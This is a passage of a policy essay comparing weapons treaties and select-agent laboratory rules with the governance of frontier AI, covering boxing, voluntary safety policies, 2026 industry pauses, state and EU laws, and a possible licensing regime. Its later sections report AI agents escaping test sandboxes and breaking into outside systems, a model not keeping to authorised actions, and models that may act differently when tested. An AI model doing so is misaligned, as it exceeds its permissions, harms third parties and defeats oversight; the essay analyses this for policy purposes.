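Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because soldiers have often dismissed them too. Erath (2026) points out in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that they have killed thousands of people since 1993, despite a treaty and a general view that they have little military value. Unlike the BWC, the chemical treaty has inspectors, but Syria used chemical weapons both before and after it joined in 2013.

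Broad agreement that a weapon is nearly useless is therefore not enough to stop everyone from using it. A government fighting rebels in its own cities may find a use for a gas that would do little against a modern army. Biological weapons would suit such a government less well, because anthrax takes days to work and then leaves the building contaminated, while chlorine drives people out of a cellar within minutes.

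The argument that biological weapons have little military value also applies mainly to battlefields. For a secret killing, a delay before the victim falls ill is an advantage, and a few milligrams are enough. The CIA kept its stockpile with such killings in mind, and South Africa's apartheid government prepared poisons and germs for use against its opponents in the 1980s, although it had joined the BWC. More recently, according to *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026), European governments at the Munich Security Conference reported a poisoning with epibatidine, a nerve toxin found in South American frogs. The BWC covers toxins whatever their origin, so a state that kept one for murder would breach it. The ban has largely held for armies, but it may have held less well for intelligence services, whose small stocks are far easier to hide.

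### The current accusations

Every year the US government reports on whether other countries are keeping their arms control promises. In its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive biological weapons programmes and expressed weaker concerns about Iran and China.

| State | American finding | What the state has declared, according to the State Department | Its reply |
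|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is breaking Articles I and II | "Nothing new to declare" on biodefence research, year after year | Denies it and accuses the United States of military biological work in Ukraine |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is breaking Articles I and II | One declaration, in 1990, reporting nothing relevant | Denies having biological weapons |
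| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research and develop agents for offensive purposes | Two incomplete declarations since 2011; earlier ones mentioned only some defensive studies | Denies seeking biological weapons |
| China | Past research with possible weapons uses raises concerns, and it may not have eliminated an old programme | A declaration every year since 1989, none mentioning an offensive programme | Says that it complies with the treaty |

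The State Department holds that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it. It cites continuing renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons, and a Russian law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. According to the Taiwanese outlet ETtoday, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told senators in March 2026 that North Korea was keeping chemical and biological weapons for use in a war or an unconventional attack.

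Readers without a security clearance can't check much of this. Renovating a virus laboratory fits a defensive programme as well as an offensive one, and the State Department keeps further details classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, but investigators found none after the invasion.

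The report's wording gives some reason to take it seriously. For example, the report states that it is unknown whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open. A purely political document would probably have made the same accusation against all four states. The finding on Russia also rests on a programme that Russia once admitted to having. It seems reasonable to believe that Russia has hidden a good deal, but it is less certain that it is producing weapons now.

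Russia's counter-accusation has weaker support. The UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about any breach. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that in June 2026 Gabbard, who was about to leave office, published material on about 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. But the number of laboratories doesn't show whether their purpose was peaceful. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov has since complained that neither Ukraine nor the United States will answer Russia's questions.

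### Do states promise only what they would do anyway?

Legal scholars and political scientists have argued for decades about whether treaties change what states do. In their 1993 article *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes take the optimistic view and argue that states mostly keep their promises. They give three reasons: governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, following an agreed rule saves them from weighing up every decision afresh, and officials generally feel that they ought to honour an agreement.

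When states fail to comply with a treaty, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time it takes to change old practices. They therefore favour reporting, technical help and persuasion over punishment.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accept that states usually comply with treaties, but argue that this may be because states usually promise what they would do anyway. They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. States can comply perfectly with a shallow treaty even if it has no effect on what they do. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because their members have more to gain by cheating.

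A rough inequality captures the point. Suppose a state would gain *G* by cheating, has a chance *p* of being caught, and would then suffer a cost *C*. If it cares only about such costs and benefits, it complies when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

*G* is about zero or even negative for a government that has no interest in germ weapons, so it complies even if nobody is watching. If a government does want them and sees a one in ten chance of being caught, the harm from exposure must be more than ten times the gain to deter it. *p* is low because there are no inspectors, and *C* may also be low because of vetoes in the Security Council.

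The BWC was therefore shallow for some members and deep for others. It required almost no change from the many states that had never had a programme, and little from the United States after 1969. It required the Soviet Union to close a programme that its leaders valued, and they refused. This is roughly what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would predict. Unclear wording or a lack of staff can't explain Biopreparat, though Chayes and Chayes never denied that deliberate cheating happens.

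Their account does fit the more ordinary failures. Many members file their yearly declarations late or never, and many lack the national laws that Article IV calls for. Most of these members probably have too few officials to do the work and aren't hiding anything. Technical help might well improve their record, but it would not have stopped Biopreparat.

### What would separate the two views?

The best evidence that the treaty works would be a state that wanted biological weapons, could build them, and stopped because of the treaty. None of the well-documented cases quite fits. The United States and Britain stopped before the treaty existed, the Soviet Union didn't stop, and Iraq was not a full member.

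Internal records could show less dramatic effects of the treaty. If officials proposed a weapons project and lawyers blocked it by citing Article I, that would support Chayes and Chayes. The CIA's bomblet tests, which became public in 2001, are a fairly close example, because American officials argued over whether the treaty allowed them. But the agency carried out the tests, and the dispute was about the limits of a defensive programme in a country that had already given up biological weapons.

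Researchers could also compare members with similar states outside the treaty, but there are very few outsiders, and some of them, such as Egypt, Israel and Syria, face unusual military threats. Nobody can reliably observe whether a state has a biological weapons programme, because both members and outsiders would keep one secret.

How states react to cheating is some evidence of why the ban has held. The United States suspected a Soviet breach from 1980 and knew of it by the early 1990s, yet as far as anyone knows it never restarted its own offensive programme. Either the low military value of biological weapons or respect for the treaty could explain this alone, but most likely both played a part.

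Changes in technology might provide a better test. If genetic engineering made biological weapons more predictable, the practical case against them would weaken, and any remaining restraint would have to come from the treaty or from revulsion. The collapse of the treaty would be another test, though an undesirable one. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, warns that the agreements on chemical and biological weapons could disappear next, after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

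### What the treaty adds

Even if the BWC never made a determined government give up its weapons, it probably changed three things.

The treaty gives governments a standard for accusing one another. Before 1975 a Soviet anthrax factory would have been alarming but lawful. After the outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, the United States could ask Moscow for an explanation, and the Soviet government had to come up with an answer. The treaty also gave Yeltsin's admission more weight, because he was admitting to a broken promise as well as an accident.

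The treaty also led to criminal laws against individuals, such as the American statute of 1989. These laws do little to stop a government from running a secret programme, because that government controls the prosecutors. They matter more for private groups and for officials who might act without their leaders' approval, as the CIA apparently did when it kept its stockpile after 1969.

The treaty also gives a state that cheats a reason to hide. Hiding is expensive and makes the weapons less useful. The Soviet Union had to disguise factories as civilian plants, keep most of its own officials in the dark and mislead foreign visitors. A government also can't deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having. Iraq could have used its warheads to avenge an attack on Baghdad, but they could hardly have deterred an attacker who didn't know about them.

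### Why hiding is evidence of a norm

A government that saw nothing wrong with biological weapons, or expected nobody else to object, would have less reason to hide them. Nuclear powers parade their missiles in public, but no member of the BWC has displayed biological weapons or publicly claimed a right to them. Accused states deny the facts or claim that their work is defensive, and in both cases they accept that an offensive programme would be wrong. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, holding that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception.

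Secrecy alone is weaker evidence, because armies hide lawful weapons too. The American programme was secret during the Second World War, when no treaty forbade it. The way the Soviet Union hid its programme is better evidence, because an army that only wants to surprise its enemies doesn't need a civilian cover story, false declarations to other governments or thirteen years of blaming an anthrax outbreak on bad meat.

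The same facts show how a state can evade the norm. Soviet leaders were unwilling to be seen preparing the weapons, so they went on preparing them in secret. When detection is unlikely, a norm of this kind may lead states to hide violations more reliably than it stops them from committing violations.

A secret programme can be worse than an open one for people living near the laboratory. The Soviet government did not tell the doctors treating patients in Sverdlovsk that anthrax had escaped from the plant, because a truthful warning would have pointed to a breach of the treaty. The treaty also gave nobody outside the country the power to inspect the plant's filters.

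## Which rules oblige AI developers to keep dangerous systems isolated?

Before powerful AI existed, people who worried about it often assumed its developers would isolate it. The computer would have no network connection, and a few people would ask it questions and check the answers before acting on them. They called this "boxing". In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined one version, an "Oracle AI" that "does not act in the world except by answering questions".

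Most of the debate about confining AI was about whether confinement would work. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that "confinement is intrinsically impractical", arguing that if a mind thought much faster than its keepers, it could eventually give them advice that set it free. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in two typed conversations, and both times the person playing the guard agreed to release him. Few people seem to have asked whether companies would confine their systems at all.

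AI developers have mostly not kept their systems isolated. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, for about nine months because it feared misuse, and then published it. It opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and the following March began connecting it to the web and to tools that run code. In July 2023 Meta let people download the weights of Llama 2, the numbers that make up the trained model, and no one can recall them once thousands of people have copied them. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, wrote that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" in September 2023, but that by February 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate computers and carry out long tasks by themselves.

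A laboratory can sell a vaccine and keep the virus contained, but an AI company mostly sells access to the model itself, and customers pay more for a model that can do things on their computers.

### Safety levels without sealed rooms

Most restraints on AI developers are promises they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first major one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

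Anthropic based the grading of its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, but it does not isolate a Level 3 model the way a BSL-3 laboratory isolates an organism. The public can still use the model under the Level 3 safeguards, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. Filters block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, only trusted users can get exemptions from the filters, and security controls make the weights harder to steal.

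Weight security, which keeps thieves from copying a model, is easy to confuse with isolation, which keeps the model from reaching outside systems. Weight security therefore resembles biosecurity, while isolation is closer to biosafety. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still give the model unrestricted access to the internet.

Anthropic's security standard also had a gap by the measure of the select agent rules. The company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover in the same month that it activated Level 3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. The anthrax letters count against this reasoning, because one person with access was apparently able to carry out the attack.

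Anthropic's current policy comes closest to isolation in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once companies rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly sabotage their work, it recommends that developers divide up and restrict what those systems can reach internally. Anthropic's own commitment at that point is to publish reports describing its models, its monitoring and the overall risk.

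### The withdrawn pledge to pause

The original policy contained a stronger promise. Its safety levels required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to a passage quoted by PC Gamer. A company that kept this promise would at least avoid building a system it couldn't contain. Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

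Its main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on every leading developer, so if one careful company stopped while the others continued, it would lose its influence and the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Some of the security it had envisaged for later models was more than any single company could provide. A report by RAND, an American research institute, had judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model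 had reached a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to buy very costly safeguards or stop work.

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If every relevant competitor can already make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In other circumstances, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The firm commitments therefore apply when a delay would hurt the company least. In a close race against careless rivals, the situation that worries most people, Anthropic would decide for itself whether to pause.

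In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. The company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Many outsiders saw the change to Anthropic's policy as a broken promise. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also pointed out that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, the obvious remedy.

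The old promise was weaker than it looked because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. After initial dismay, they decided that an honest, limited policy was better than a strict one the company would not follow.

The collective action argument depends partly on how much a lead is worth. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that countries gain little by sacrificing safety rules for speed, because AI capabilities spread so quickly. It cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. A company that paused would therefore lose its lead quickly, but it would have lost most of that lead soon anyway.

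Whoever is right about the merits, the episode is fairly strong evidence about how voluntary promises hold up under competition. Anthropic kept its commitments on Level 3 safeguards, which it could meet at what it called reasonable cost, but withdrew the more demanding promise before it had to keep it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made much the same point about treaties.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

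Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work anyway, after AI agents they were testing had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

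OpenAI went further in September, after another incident. It said it would stop its most capable models from using tools in training, testing or ordinary operation, according to the Press Trust of India. Without tools, a model can produce text but can't operate other software. This was probably the closest a leading developer had come to isolating its best systems, about three and a half years after OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to the web. Reuters then relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which, in internal tests, had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

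No law required the August pauses, so they are evidence of voluntary restraint. Both companies gave up time while competitors kept working, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Anthropic's argument in February. But the pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work. The two companies also had similar trouble at the same time, so neither risked falling far behind the other.

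Unlike the molecular biologists who paused their experiments in 1974, OpenAI stopped only after its agents had broken out. It said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The decision was OpenAI's own, whatever its outside advisers thought. Both companies presumably also had lawsuits and new legislation in mind, as biotechnology companies did when they promised to follow the NIH Guidelines.

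### A one-page accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page that sets out four layers of checks:

- controls on models during training and use
- an internal team to make sure that the controls work
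- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the company's board to oversee the rest

The first layer addresses escapes directly. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes each company's commitment to ensure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This specifies the result that isolation is meant to achieve but leaves the method to the company, much as the select agent regulations require procedures "sufficient to contain" a pathogen. Unlike a laboratory, which can lose its registration for falling short of that standard, a company faces no penalty for falling short of the accord.

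Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The companies can police themselves by different standards because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. The accord could therefore become a draft for legislation or a reason to delay it.

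An earlier federal scheme is also voluntary. Newsday reports that an executive order, which Crowell & Moring dates to June, lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. An examination at that stage is late for a system that might cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

### Little hold through funding or treaties

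Funding conditions are a major means of regulating biology in the United States, but they barely affect the leading AI companies. These companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so no agency can withhold it the way the NIH can withhold grants. The July 2026 policy on dangerous life sciences research leaves most purely computational work unrestricted, even when a federal grant funds it. Government purchasing could give officials some influence, but only over companies that want the contracts.

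The government also publishes voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2023. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no rule on keeping a model off the internet. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't regulate AI models.

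### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce serious risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

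The Commission can also restrict a model's availability on the European market or have it withdrawn or recalled. Withdrawal would keep a model away from European customers, but it wouldn't by itself cut the model off from the internet in its developer's own data centre.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter includes sandboxes (walled-off environments for running software) among the measures to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must satisfy the Commission in some other way. The select agent regulations have a similar relationship to the CDC/NIH biosafety manual.

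### Three American states

As of 2 December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some states have passed their own AI laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also starts to apply at the beginning of that year.

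| Law | Isolation | Security | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, though the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | Without undue delay | Not routine, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| California, SB 53 | No | A published plan for protecting unreleased weights | Within 15 days | No |
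| New York, RAISE Act | No | A published plan for protecting unreleased weights | Within 72 hours | No, though a new research centre will help the state review company frameworks |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | A published safety framework | Yes | Yes |

California's and New York's laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but most duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters.

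The central duty is to publish a safety framework. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a framework in New York must explain how the company finds and reduces serious risks, governs itself internally and protects the weights of models it has not yet released. Because the last requirement covers only unreleased models, the company must describe how it protects the weights from theft but may still publish the same weights for anyone to download.

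Every three months, large developers must also send New York a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. California requires similar summaries. These requirements come closest to the concern behind boxing, since they cover models that only the company's staff can reach. Companies must assess and describe the risk, but they don't have to disconnect the model.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later. The state registers companies but doesn't license particular models or experiments. A developer can train a new system without asking permission, whereas a microbiologist working under the select agent rules has to amend a registration to use another freezer room.

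These laws give voluntary promises some legal force. In California, a large developer must follow the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In New York, the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules could. That is a good argument against writing a particular kind of sandbox into a statute, but a weaker one against a general duty to contain dangerous systems, like the containment duty that registered laboratories already have.

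The fines are small for such companies. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin, and the largest developers earn many times that threshold. The state laws also do not let officials stop a company's research, whereas regulators can stop a laboratory's work by suspending its registration. Publicity may deter companies more than the fines do, because a customer or an insurer can read the framework and see that the company broke it.

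The thresholds also leave out some models that matter for biology, because specialised biological tools generally need far less computing power than the state laws specify. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The developers of Evo 2, a model that can write genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data as a precaution. Other researchers later trained the published model on data from 110 such viruses and partly restored the missing ability. Isolating the model would have prevented this, but it would also have kept it from the scientists it was built for.

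Congress may still change the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed changes that would let more protective state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that her Republican co-author had not agreed to them. Other attempts to override the states came from an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, so a law that simply wipes out the state rules is less likely.

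### Did the incidents break any of these rules?

When AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. California's had, but it requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably meet neither test.

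Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue at length over whether an agent that escapes from a hacking test fits that description. New York's shorter deadline won't help much if an incident doesn't count as critical.

Laboratories must report even a release that harms nobody, which is a much lower threshold than California sets for AI developers. Under the same rule, a developer would have to report any agent that escaped its sandbox, even if it did no damage.

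How European law applies is also uncertain. The Commission has only had the power to impose fines since August, after some of the break-ins. The Act also mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, so a model still being tested may fall outside it until release.

Older laws cover the harm more directly but are harder to apply to the developer. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. An engineer who misconfigured a test probably didn't intend that, and prosecutors can't charge a model. The organisations affected could sue for negligence, and a court would have to decide what precautions a reasonable developer takes. A developer that ignored its own published framework would find it hard to defend itself.

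None of the US or European laws appears to require isolation as such. A company could bind itself by promising in its California framework to keep certain models off the internet, and the state could then fine it for breaking the promise. But the company could remove the promise, provided that it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

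## Could a select agent regime be built for AI?

Most of the select agent rules have a workable AI counterpart. A government could register developers, vet their staff, inspect their data centres and make them report escapes. The list of agents is harder to copy, because nobody can identify a dangerous model as reliably as a microbiologist can identify plague bacteria. Controls on possession also largely stop working once a developer has published a model's weights.

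| Part of the select agent regime | Possible AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| List of agents and toxins | A threshold of computing power or of tested ability | Poorly, since both measures are rough |
| Registration | Registration of developers and large data centres | Well |
| Vetting of staff | The same checks for people who can copy weights or switch off safeguards | Well for people, but not for AI systems that do the same jobs |
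| Inspection | Outside tests of the model, its sandbox and its security | Fairly well, if inspectors come often enough |
| Approval of transfers | Approval before weights go to another company or to the public | Well before publication, hardly at all afterwards |
| Approval of restricted experiments | Approval of certain training runs | Partly, since nobody knows beforehand what a run will produce |
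| Reports of theft, loss and release | Reports of stolen weights and escaped agents | Well |
| Offence of unregistered possession | Offence of training or holding a listed model without a licence | Well against companies, poorly against people who download a file |

### What would go on the list?

A laboratory can usually tell whether it has an organism on the select agent list. A list for AI would have to rely on measuring either the computing power used to train a model or what the model can do.

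A developer can work out the computing power before it starts. For an ordinary language model, the number of calculations *C* is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. One trillion weights and 50 trillion tokens give 3 × 10^26 calculations, three times the threshold in the California and New York laws. But this measures effort, which is only loosely related to danger, and specialised biological tools generally fall below the threshold.

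Tests of ability measure the danger more directly, but a developer can run them only once training is under way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is one company's version of such a list. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability, OpenAI doesn't release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest security to its Astra models because it judged they might have reached the Critical level in hacking. It makes sense to act before the company is certain, because waiting for proof might mean waiting for another break-in.

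A law could use computing power to determine who has to register and run tests, then use the test results to determine which safeguards apply, much as Tier 1 status does for pathogens.

The criminal offence is harder to transfer to AI. Officials could probably enforce a ban on unlicensed training, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A ban on possessing a model's weights would work only while few people have them. When the United States began requiring holders of select agents to register in 2003, the rule covered a few hundred institutions. Thousands of people may have downloaded a published model, mostly for harmless reasons, and nobody has a list of them. Lawmakers would probably have to exempt models that are already public and concentrate on future ones.

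### Licences, evaluators and safety cases

Proposals to license AI developers predate the incidents of 2026. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate committee an agency that would license work above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, listed licensing among the ways to enforce such standards. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly. An executive order by President Biden that October required developers to report training runs above 10^26 calculations to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

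After AI agents broke into outside systems, the companies themselves asked for binding rules. Chris Lehane set out OpenAI's case on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). According to the Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the company wanted Congress to mandate testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports for the most advanced systems. Lehane wanted binding rules because AI may speed up its own development, which he thought voluntary commitments could not handle.

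Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued the same month that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He followed this on 30 November with an outline for legislation. The size of the risk, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues, depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

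- A company would assess the risks when it starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the company with access close to an employee's.
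- The company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Officials could block a model that reached a set level of ability without matching safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants a law because he thinks even one company abandoning its promises could endanger the public.

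Anthropic has already put some of this into practice. It works with embedded evaluators, and it has moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January. It also plans to try a waiting period of 14 days, though it recommends 60 to 90 for everyone. Presumably it thinks it can't wait that long unless its rivals do too.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already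 use safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that it will struggle to make its own as rigorous because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

These proposals have made little progress in Washington. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though it could advance once Democrats control Congress in January.

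Other critics think licensing would permit too much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. A ban would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the select agent rules, which let dangerous research continue under supervision. Like a list of regulated systems, it would still have to define which systems it covers, in this case those that are too powerful.

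### One training run, step by step

Suppose a Californian company plans the run of 3 × 10^26 calculations described above, under a law modelled on the select agent rules.

An AI company would register, name a responsible official and describe its data centres and planned work, almost exactly as a laboratory does now. If the company rents its chips, the data centre's owner should register too. The rule that registrants must get approval for changes would need loosening, because engineers may adjust a training run every day, while a microbiologist can reasonably ask permission to use another freezer room. Approval would also have to come faster. In 2024 the select agent programme approved a laboratory application that dated from 2019, and after five years an AI company would probably no longer want to train the model it had applied for.

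The FBI would then check the staff who could copy the weights or switch off the safeguards. Its search for criminal convictions would work as well for engineers as for microbiologists. But OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A model has no criminal record, so its suitability would have to be assessed with tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

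The next step is the safety case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) summarises OpenAI's guidelines, under which the documents must cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, how it isolates the model, and how it monitors the model. A colleague from outside the team looks for holes in the argument and writes a "dissent report". Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

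Biosafety committees might benefit from copying the dissent report. But the people with a veto all work for the company, and they know what a delay would cost it. Under a select agent law, an outside inspector would also have to approve training before it began. This would probably be the law's biggest change for a company that already follows OpenAI's guidelines.

The model stays cut off from the internet during the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company restructured its research systems after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. A sandbox limits what the model can do, a virtual machine separates it from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut off the whole cluster. These layers roughly correspond to a laboratory's cabinet, room and building.

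Unlike bacteria, however, AI models can look for a way out. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape, whereas a registered BSL-3 laboratory has to verify its containment once a year. The company also no longer relies on sandboxing alone and monitors what the models do. A regulator that visited once a year would learn little about such a system, which is a good argument for evaluators who work on site.

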